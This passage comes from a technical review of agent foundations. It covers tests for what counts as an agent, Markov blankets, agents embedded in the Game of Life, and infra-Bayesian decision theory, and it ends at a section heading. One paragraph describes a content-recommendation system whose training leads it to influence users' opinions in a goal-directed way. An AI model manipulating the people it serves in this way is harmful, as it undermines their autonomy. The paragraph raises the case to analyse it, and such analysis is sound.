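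The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person's stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a learning program that uses a neural network, one can likewise draw the boundary between agent and world around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that this choice can change which policy counts as optimal.

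Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we use to describe causes. A formal test can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another, even though a bird flapping its wings seems to act and a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball seems not to.

Goals are too easy to attribute to systems. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were to output 20 degrees, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. Similarly, when one infers rewards from behaviour, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. To exclude such answers, one needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that one attribute goals where doing so is useful.

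A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

This argument shows that we have to make some choices before we can call a thermostat an agent. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the argument does not show that they are all equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues do not yet have such rules for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, leave a formal definition and proof to later work, and do not say how to choose a frame.

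### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for agents by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is good at blocking water, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

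Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. Because of ice, it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it will start choosing left. It will also choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four.

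Kenton and colleagues formalize the test by giving each variable a "mechanism", the rule for how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, the mechanism for its position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for its reward is the location of the cheese. The experimenter varies one mechanism, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether the remaining one changes. The experimenter runs two further experiments to identify decisions and goals.

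1. *Decisions.* The experimenter cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects, for example by placing the mouse in a square at random whatever it does. If its decision rule then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding for the sake of those effects.
2. *Goals.* The experimenter cuts a variable off from its own effects. If the mouse's position no longer influences whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. It adapts to the location of the cheese without any further effect, so getting cheese is a goal.

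Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every agent, decision and goal under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents always respond optimally to the changes and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Nobody could run all these experiments on a person or a large AI system, but one can often work out what the results would be.

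Whether a system counts as an agent depends on what is included in it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, an AI system whose training has finished usually counts as an agent only when its training process is included. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents owe much of their apparent purpose to whatever made them.

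They also use the test to correct mistaken analyses of AI systems. One proposal for content recommendation rewards the system for clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that the system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if designers train that model on past users' reactions to recommendations, a change in how people react would change the model and therefore the system's policy. The system would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

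In another example, a learning system has a critic, which estimates the reward for each action, and an actor, which takes the action with the highest estimate. A detailed description of the system contains two agents, the critic, whose goal is accurate estimates, and the actor, whose goal is high ones. A coarser description contains a single agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions, but they reject one that treats the critic as the only agent, because it implies that the system is not trying to affect its reward.

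*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write the mouse example as a causal model with mechanisms or as an ordinary one with the same causal structure, and their procedure finds an agent only in the first. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their answers depend on the choice of variables, and Abel and colleagues cite this as evidence for their own thesis. The test is still informative once the variables are fixed, because experiments can then disprove a claim about agency.

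### Markov blankets

Instead of experiments, one could look for a statistical boundary. Let $z$ stand for the states inside a system, $s$ for the states outside it and $b$ for the states in between. Then $b$ is a Markov blanket if

$$p(s, z \mid b) = p(s \mid b)\,p(z \mid b).$$

Given the state of the blanket, the outside provides no further information about the inside. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that some writers use "Markov blanket" for any set with this property and call the smallest such set the Markov boundary.

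Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a statistical tool for identifying which variables one needs to know to estimate another. According to *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020), later work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others used them to describe how an organism interacts with its surroundings. In that work, the blanket consists of sensory states, which carry influence from the outside to the inside, and active states, which carry influence the other way. A robot's camera and wheels would play these roles. The idea is central to Friston's free energy principle, a theory on which systems that keep themselves distinct from their surroundings behave as if they were predicting those surroundings.

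Two things can interact only through a barrier and still have no Markov blanket between them. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) points out that Friston's theory drew its intuitions from networks without feedback, where the connections show where the blanket is. The connections may not show this in systems with feedback. Suppose a lamp stays on or off for an hour, and a robot sees it only through an unreliable camera. The robot's memory combines many past readings, so it is a better guide to the lamp than the camera's latest reading. Knowing the camera's present state therefore does not make the memory and the lamp independent, even though all the robot's information came through the camera.

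*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which defends the free energy principle, accepts that blankets are hard to construct in small systems but argues that essentially all physical systems have them, since most are large. If so, even a rock has a blanket, and having one cannot distinguish agents from other things. Defenders say the theory applies to "things" in general, which it defines partly by their blankets. That is consistent, but anyone looking for agents still needs another test.

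Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They object that writers have given Friston blankets the credibility of Pearl blankets. *The empire strikes back* (2021) answers that both are the same construct applied in different mathematical settings, and that one can use the free energy principle as a modelling tool without claiming that the boundaries are real. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful but prefer a continuum between the two readings. Treating blankets only as a tool, as *The empire strikes back* allows, protects the theory from the objection, but finding a blanket then shows only that a model with that boundary works, which a choice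 of frame would also show.

### An agent that its world computes

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, start with the physics of a world and ask what an agent inside it would look like. Their agent is a region of the world, and the world's rules carry out the agent's calculations, as in Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence.

They call a world a universal-local environment if it is both universal, meaning its rules can simulate any computer program, and local, meaning every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on a limited neighbourhood. One example is the Game of Life, an unlimited grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. People have built patterns in it that work as universal computers.

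Locality limits how fast influence can spread. A cell's state one step ahead depends on its present state and those of its 8 neighbours. Two steps ahead, it depends on 24 surrounding cells, and ten steps ahead, on 440. The boundary of a region over $k$ steps consists of the cells outside it whose present state can affect the region $k$ steps later.

An embedded automaton is a machine that the world simulates in this way. It has input, output and internal cells, a rule for updating its internal state and a rule for producing output. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, for some $k$, the boundary of the internal cells over $k$ steps is exactly the set of input cells, the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process. This is the standard model in reinforcement learning of a world whose full state the agent cannot see. The equivalence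 holds because, under this condition, the internal state $k$ steps later depends only on the present internal state and input.

The theorem treats the fixed channels of a dualistic agent as a property that a region of the world may or may not have. The condition fails if a moving pattern can enter through cells that are not inputs. However, the condition is permissive. A pattern that enters through the input cells and wrecks the machine only puts it into another internal state, so the formalism doesn't distinguish learning something from being destroyed. The automaton's cells also stay in one place, whereas gliders and people move. And over a single step, the internal cells of any patch meet the condition if all the cells around them count as inputs. As with Markov blankets, meeting the condition identifies a boundary but doesn't show that there is an agent behind it.

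A second result is that an embedded automaton always has limited capacity. In the Game of Life, ten internal cells have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. With an unchanging input, the automaton must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. Adding cells only delays the repetition. The world has no such limit, because its grid is infinite and it can run any program. Every automaton therefore has patterns of input and output that it cannot produce. Lewandowski and colleagues add that an automaton needs some minimum number of cells and may need several steps of the world for one step of its own, so it generally cannot perceive or act at the finest scale of its world.

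### Interactivity and the big world hypothesis

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis. They argued that because the world is bigger than the agent, the agent may be unable to learn the best fixed way to behave and should keep adapting to the part of the world it currently faces. Researchers had modelled this by limiting an agent's memory, computing time or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits can be ad hoc, and that they prevent researchers from studying what happens as agents grow. A universal-local environment needs no imposed limits, because every agent in it is a finite part of an unlimited world.

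The hypothesis also says that an agent should never stop learning. To make this part precise, Lewandowski and colleagues define a quantity called interactivity. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces the string $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$. An agent's interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}),$$

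where past and future are records of its inputs and outputs. If the shortest program for the future has 1,000 bits without the past and 200 bits with it, interactivity is 800. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future is simple to begin with. An agent that behaves at random also scores close to zero, because its past does not help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but predictable from experience.

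The first theorem about interactivity places the highest achievable score between a fixed fraction of the agent's capacity and its full capacity, apart from constants, so a larger agent can always aim for a higher score. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates the whole record, which is questionable because the record also includes inputs. If the world kept repeating one very long random message, even a tiny agent would have a complicated future that could be predicted from its past. The limit is more convincing for an agent whose only inputs are its own outputs.

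No program can compute $K$ in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. Their agent includes a predictor of its own future inputs and outputs. They measure the predictor's errors over the coming steps twice, once with the predictor frozen and once while it continues to learn, and redefine interactivity as the amount by which learning reduces the total squared error. They prove that an agent maximising this quantity does worse if it stops learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two totals are equal and interactivity is zero. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn everything it needs to predict, and further learning doesn't reduce the error.

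They then tested which kinds of neural network can maintain a high score. The agent has no outside world and sees only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A policy network turns the last action into the next one, and a linear predictor forecasts a weighted sum of future actions. At each step, the policy plans ten actions ahead. The program calculates the errors of the frozen and learning predictors on this plan and adjusts the policy to widen the gap between the two errors. The agent then takes one action, and the predictor learns from it.

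Lewandowski and colleagues compared two types of policy network, with at most four layers. *Deep linear* networks have several layers that together still compute a linear function. *Deep nonlinear* networks also set negative values to zero between layers, which ordinarily lets them represent more functions. The linear networks sustained their interactivity, and their actions resembled a wave whose shape kept changing. The nonlinear networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. Widening the linear networks raised their score slightly, while adding layers raised it a great deal but made it fluctuate more.

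The result may reflect the training method more than the networks. Adjusting the policy requires tracing effects back through ten planned steps of up to four layers each, or up to 40 layers in all. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that such calculations are often unstable and that this could explain part of the difference. They also found it hard to tune the settings fairly for agents that never stop learning. Because the experiment had no outside world, it tested continual adaptation but none of the claims about being embedded.

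The theory makes the first half of the big world hypothesis precise, since any agent inside a universal-local environment is smaller than its world. The second half, that the agent must keep learning, depends on its goal. An agent that seeks interactivity must do so because the definition of interactivity rewards learning. If the goal is only to survive, the unchanging block of four cells in the Game of Life succeeds perfectly without learning. To show that agents with ordinary goals should never stop learning, one would also have to show that they keep encountering new things that matter to those goals.

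### The same system under different accounts

Applied to the same object, these accounts give different answers.

| Account | Rock that blocks a pipe | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian frames | An agent in any frame that gives it options | An agent in any frame that gives it options |
| Causal test | Not an agent | An agent only together with its designers |
| Markov blankets | Has a boundary, if nearly all physical things do | Has a boundary, if nearly all physical things do |
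| Embedded automata | At most a machine that never changes its output | A machine with very little memory |

Some of the disagreement disappears once one separates the question of where a system ends from the question of whether it contains an agent. Markov blankets and embedded automata are ways of finding the boundary, while the causal test is used to check whether what lies inside responds to the consequences of its actions. One could propose a boundary using either of the first two methods, then apply the causal test to check for an agent within it.

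The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, is harder to resolve in this way. A frame where one copy is the agent and the other is part of the environment has two rows and two columns, and defecting gives the agent a better outcome in both columns. If the two copies together are the agent, the frame has two rows and one column, because the copies always act alike, and cooperating gives each copy a better outcome than defecting.

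If the copies ran in the Game of Life, they would occupy separate patches of the grid, each with its own inputs and outputs, so under the physical account they would be two automata. But the first frame includes two worlds that can never occur, those in which the copies choose differently. The causal test doesn't give an independent answer, because its result depends on whether the experimenter's diagram has one variable for the shared program or a separate variable for each copy's decision rule. An agent could know exactly which cells it occupies and still not know whether its choice determines what the other copy will do.

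## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is true, from 2020

An embedded agent has no room for a true description of its world, wherever one draws the agent's boundary. A Bayesian predictor can still do nearly as well as its best hypothesis. Acting is harder because the agent's hypotheses may all fit what it has seen and still be badly wrong about an action it has not tried, or about how other agents will react to it.

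Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of learning and choice for this situation. Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, explains that the theory does not assume an environment simple enough to compute. It assumes only that the environment has some properties that are easy to compute, and aims for good behaviour on that basis. (Diffractor is Appel's pen name, and Appel credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems.)

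### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

One such property is that every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0. Suppose this holds and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent could compute. An ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability to every bit, including the odd ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0. In some of these distributions the odd bits are fair coin tosses, in others they are all 1, and in others they follow patterns of any complexity. If the even bits are always 0, the true process is in the set.

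A set of this kind is a credal set if it contains all mixtures of its members and all their limits. The agent gives no probabilities to the members. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds. The agent values a policy by its expected utility $u$ under the least favourable member of the set $\Psi$,

$$\min_{\mu \in \Psi} E_\mu[u],$$

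and picks the policy for which this number is highest. Kosoy and Appel use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the least favourable member.

Suppose someone sells the agent tickets that pay 1 dollar if a given bit is 0. For an even bit, the ticket is worth a dollar under every distribution in the set, so the agent will pay any price below a dollar. For an odd bit, some distribution in the set makes the ticket worthless, so the agent refuses it even at 10 cents. It also refuses a 10-cent ticket that pays if the same odd bit is 1. No single probability distribution could justify both refusals, because each outcome would need a probability of at most 10 per cent, and the two must add up to 100. Yet the agent will buy both tickets together for 20 cents, since one of them is sure to pay.

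People often choose in a similar way. Many would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one whose mixture they don't know, whichever colour wins. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) points out that Bayesian decision theory cannot explain this, because symmetry would make the probability of red 50 per cent for both urns.

If the agent instead averaged over the set, for example by treating the odd bits as fair coin tosses, it would assign definite probabilities to bits it knows nothing about. It would then pay 40 cents for a ticket on an odd bit, and a seller who knew the bits could sell it only losing tickets. An agent that values bets by their worst case can expect at least that value no matter who chooses the odd bits.

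An agent that doesn't know the rule in advance can consider many such hypotheses, one for each rule it can think of, and give them ordinary prior weights. Its list then needs to include a true rule about part of the world, rather than a true description of the whole. This is a much weaker condition than a grain of truth, but if no useful rule on the list holds, the theory guarantees the agent nothing useful.

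### Keeping later choices in line with earlier plans

The obvious way to update a set of distributions is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. Diffractor gives an example where this makes the agent abandon a good plan. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it names the side that is showing, and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

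Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so any good plan includes it. That leaves the choice of what to say when the coin lands heads.

| Plan | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say whatever the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The better plan is to always say "tails". But suppose the coin lands heads and the agent applies Bayes' rule to each environment. Heads had probability one half in both, so both remain possible. Each answer now yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both answers have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

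The agent has left out the value of the case that did not occur. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have received 1 in COPY but only 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Weighted by the probability of tails, these payoffs add 0.5 and 0.25 to the plan's value. With them included, "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while "heads" is worth 1 and 0.25. The worst cases are again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent says "tails".

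Each member of the set must therefore carry more than a probability distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe it as a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, which gives a return $g$ the value $\lambda E_\mu[g] + b$. The scale $\lambda$ reflects how probable this member made the observations so far, and the offset $b$ is the value from cases that did not occur. When the agent makes an observation, each pair changes as follows:

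$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)\,g)\big).$$

Here $L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others. The first part keeps only the histories that fit, and the second part adds the expected return from the histories that the observation excluded. An infradistribution is a set of such pairs, rescaled so that a return of always 0 is worth 0 and a return of always 1 is worth 1. If the set contains only one pair, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. In 1993, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described the right way to update, in terms of preferences between actions.

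To stay consistent in this way, the agent has to remember its plan as well as its evidence, because the offsets depend on what it would have done in the cases that did not occur. If it would have said "heads" when the coin landed tails, the offset for COPY would be 0 instead of 0.5, and its best answer on heads would be "heads".

The example also assumes that the agent's policy does not randomise. If the agent said "heads" a quarter of the time when the coin landed heads, it would guarantee itself 0.625. Diffractor treats any randomising device as part of the environment, because an embedded agent cannot assume that nothing else can read or bias its source of random numbers.

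### Newcomb's problem

If the opaque box may be full or empty and the agent assigns no probabilities to these cases, taking both boxes guarantees 1,000 dollars, while taking only the opaque box could yield nothing. An agent using simple worst-case reasoning therefore takes both. Kosoy and Appel use a device they call the Nirvana trick to recommend taking only the opaque box.

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the predictor with a set of environments, each with a fixed prediction built in. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction, the agent enters "Nirvana", a state of very high or infinite reward.

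| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy always avoids Nirvana, so the worst case is always one in which the prediction is right. The agent therefore takes one box. Each environment responds only to the agent's actions, but the choice of the worst environment depends on the agent's whole policy, which is how the policy can affect the contents of the box.

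The trick and the offsets together make the agent pay in counterfactual mugging, even after it has seen the coin land tails. In the environment where Omega predicted payment, the offset is half of 100 dollars, or 50, and paying costs half of 10 dollars, so the agent ends up with 45. Refusing would contradict that prediction, so the worst case for refusing is the environment where Omega predicted refusal, which is worth 0. The agent therefore does what updateless decision theory recommends, even though it updates on what it sees.

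Diffractor admits that the simplest form of the trick needs repair. If Nirvana is infinitely good, the theory covers every problem of this type, but the mathematics is ugly. If Nirvana is a reward of 1 in every later step, the mathematics is more elegant, but the theory covers fewer problems. Appel later wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows naturally from the mathematics. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the probabilities in an environment may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction. A contradiction adds no loss, so it is never the worst case for an agent that judges policies by their worst expected loss.

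The version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is harder. Suppose the agent would take only the one box if it saw a million dollars in it. In one environment, the built-in prediction is that the agent would take both, so the box is empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the prediction, and it receives only 1,000 dollars. Its worst case is the same as for an agent that would have taken both. If there is a small chance that the box is full by mistake, the agent sometimes contradicts the prediction, and Murphy has to avoid that environment. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers this noisy version, along with others in which the agent meets the same problem repeatedly. It also states a theorem linking the best policy in the infra-Bayesian model to the best policy in the original problem. The theorem requires pseudocausality, which means roughly that the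 outcome cannot depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring.

Aryal and colleagues programmed an infra-Bayesian agent to play Newcomb's problem with prizes of 1 and 10 dollars. It took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent, which is the best policy. This is a weak test, because the programmers gave the agent all the payoffs and specified how the prediction depended on its policy. The agent had nothing to learn, and any agent that compared policies using this information would have made the same choices.

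A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why not simply combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory. Another participant answered that the main reason is realizability. That seems right. Infra-Bayesianism can reproduce an existing theory's advice, as it does in Newcomb's problem, but its distinctive contribution is to agents whose hypotheses are all false.

### Finding oneself among the computations

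The agent in these problems still has fixed channels for its actions and observations. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removes these channels. The theory addresses Bensinger's problem of naturalized induction. Bensinger's learner needed a bridge hypothesis to connect its experiences with physical states, whereas Kosoy and Appel calculate the connection from the agent's hypothesis about the world.

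Each hypothesis concerns both the physical state of the world and the outputs of computations. The "bridge transform" determines from such a hypothesis which computations the world runs. For example, suppose the world contains one lamp, and the agent knows a program $P$ but has not worked out whether it outputs 0 or 1. The agent considers two hypotheses, each of which allows only some combinations of output and lamp state.

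| Hypothesis | Allowed combinations | Lamp is on: is output 0 still allowed? | Does the world run $P$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp shows $P$'s output | (0, off), (1, on) | No | Yes |
| The lamp is always on | (0, on), (1, on) | Yes | Not necessarily |

The transform holds the physical state fixed, substitutes a different output, and checks whether the hypothesis still allows the combination. Under the hypothesis that the lamp shows $P$'s output, a lit lamp rules out an output of 0. The physical state therefore determines what $P$ outputs, and this is what the theory means by the world running $P$. If the lamp is always on, its state gives no information about $P$.

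Formally, the transform adds to each combination a set $\alpha$ of outputs that the physical facts leave open. If the lamp is on because it shows $P$'s output, $\alpha$ can contain only 1, but if the lamp is always on, $\alpha$ may contain both 0 and 1. The definition also always allows a smaller $\alpha$, so a hypothesis never rules out that the world runs more computations than its physical state requires.

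This test would not work with ordinary probabilities, because it also compares probabilities. Suppose the agent believed that the lamp is always on and gave each output of $P$ a probability of one half. Substituting 0 wherever $P$ outputs 1 would give the combination (0, on) a probability of 1, whereas the hypothesis gives it one half. The test would fail, and $P$ would count as running even though the lamp does not depend on it. With precise probabilities, nearly every program would count as running all the time. The agent needs Knightian uncertainty about a program's output to ask meaningfully whether the world runs that program.

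Now let $P$ be the agent's own program, with 1 meaning "switch the lamp on". Under the hypothesis that the lamp shows $P$'s output, the agent locates itself in the world as the program that controls the lamp. To evaluate the policy of outputting 1, it leaves out cases in which the world runs $P$ and $P$ outputs 0, much as it left out failed predictions in Newcomb's problem. In the remaining cases, the lamp is on. Under the other hypothesis, the agent's choice does not affect the lamp.

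If two lamps in different places both show $P$'s output, the agent's choice determines both. This suggests an answer to the twin prisoner's dilemma, which a map of the agent's physical boundary could not settle. If the hypothesis treats both players' moves as outputs of one program, the agent chooses for both and cooperates. The theory can also represent the anvil that threatened AIXI's computer, by describing a world where nothing depends on the agent's program after the anvil falls.

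The agent's utility function depends on which computations the world runs and what they output, so its hypotheses can describe physical states in different terms. An agent could switch from classical to quantum physics without the crisis de Blanc described. Its designers would still have to express what they care about as facts about computations.

### The monotonicity problem

Physicalist agents cannot have every kind of preference. Suppose $P$ simulates a person in pain, and the agent would like the world not to run it. Even if no physical fact depends on $P$, the bridge transform allows for the possibility that the world runs it. In the worst case, the world runs $P$ whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to try to prevent the suffering. If $P$ simulates a happy person instead, the worst case is that the world does not run it, so the agent has a reason to make sure it does.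 To avoid this asymmetry, the original theory imposes the monotonicity principle, which allows only utility functions that never fall when the world runs more computations.

Most people's preferences violate it, since they would prefer that torture not happen at all. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* traces the problem to worst-case reasoning itself. An ordinary reasoner might suspect that a vast universe contains many hidden tortures and many hidden ice creams, but it has no reason to expect more of one than the other, so it still avoids torture. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst case, in which the hidden tortures exist and the hidden ice creams do not. A possible repair is to count every copy of an experience in full, instead of assuming that further copies matter less. But physicalism relies heavily on a strong form of that assumption, so Kosoy and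 Appel would have to rework the theory.

Reviewing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after it appeared, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", though physicalism was still her best guess about naturalized induction. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls monotonicity the earlier version's biggest limitation and offers new definitions that don't require it. If they work, the problem came from the details of the construction, not from the basic idea that what exists depends on which computations the universe runs.

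### The cost of caution

Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent pass up easy gains. In one of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, arm 1 of a gambling machine pays 1 dollar with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities each round. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees it an average of at least 40 cents per round, however often arm 1 has paid better. This makes sense if an adversary controls the machine, but otherwise the agent wastes chances to earn more from arm 1.

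In another experiment, a machine has two arms, which pay out with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the agent also occasionally loses 1,000 when it pulls the better-paying arm. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected value. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for its world.

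| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Aryal and colleagues report how much reward caution loses in safe worlds, but their comparison overstates the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in risky ones. The regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm carried about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the average loss per pull was 10. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would still avoid that arm if it assigned risky worlds a probability above just 4 per cent. The experiment mainly shows the danger of a confident but wrong prior.

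The objection that an infra-Bayesian agent is too cautious is weaker when the agent has more than one hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that several hypotheses of this kind can be true at once. An agent that learns successfully does about as well, on average, as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose arm 1 always pays with probability at least 0.6, and this is one of the agent's hypotheses. A successful learner must then eventually earn an average of about 60 cents or more. The agent that stuck to arm 2 had only the hypothesis about wide intervals, so it had nothing to learn. An infra-Bayesian agent's caution therefore depends on how many useful regularities it can represent.

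### Learning guarantees and the computation they need

Appel and Kosoy make the standard of success exact. Let $V^*$ be the best average reward per round that the true hypothesis guarantees. After $T$ rounds, the agent's regret is

$$T\,V^* - E[\text{total reward}].$$

The environment may choose outcomes adversarially, within the limits the hypothesis sets, and react to everything the agent has done. The agent learns if its regret grows more slowly than $T$ raised to some power below 1, because its average shortfall per round then tends to zero. Appel and Kosoy characterise the classes of hypotheses that an agent can learn in this sense. The best earlier bound on regret for repeated tasks with a fixed number of states and actions grew as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of attempts, and theirs grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

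Their method learns the hypotheses through a prediction market, an idea they take partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the market's forecasts stray from what the hypothesis allows. The program sets odds that hold the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever.

One extra bettor profits when the market's reward forecast is too high. The market needs this bettor because a forecast can fit a true hypothesis and still be wrong. If the hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm that actually yields 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 fits the hypothesis, but an agent that relied on that forecast would overvalue the arm.

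*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without action. The learner may give several answers at once, and it succeeds if one of them is right and the true hypothesis allows all of them. For every class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in $N$ rounds either stays roughly constant, grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, or grows in proportion to $N$, in which case the learner's error rate does not approach zero.

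None of Appel and Kosoy's guarantees comes with a fast algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a fast algorithm for a special case. In this case, the agent's options are points in one solid ball and the possible outcomes are points in another, and the balls may have many dimensions. Rewards depend linearly on both the option and the outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy for each option.

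The simpler version of their learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible. It picks the option with the best worst case within that region and repeats it for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it. The region starts small, so the learner is initially optimistic about its options, and it spends no rounds on outcomes that the environment never produces. Kosoy and Pathak show that it needs few enlargements and that its regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

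An improved version ends a block early when the evidence against the current region is strong enough, and its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner's regret can grow at a slower rate. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement from their notes.

Small changes to the special case make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions, instead of a ball. This is awkward because the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The problem also becomes hard if the options form a shape with many flat faces, or if the equations are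 slightly more complicated. In all these cases, finding the best option is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best option is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning the hypothesis well enough to act on it is hard.

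## Universal agents that predict their own actions, 2023 to 2026

An infra-Bayesian agent handles a world too big for it by leaving part of that world undescribed. Since 2023, another line of research has kept ordinary Bayesian prediction and studied versions of AIXI that predict their own actions as well as their percepts, as an agent must if it is part of the world it predicts. Standard AIXI predicts only its percepts. It treats its own actions as free choices and assumes that it will choose well at every future step.

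### Learning one's own policy

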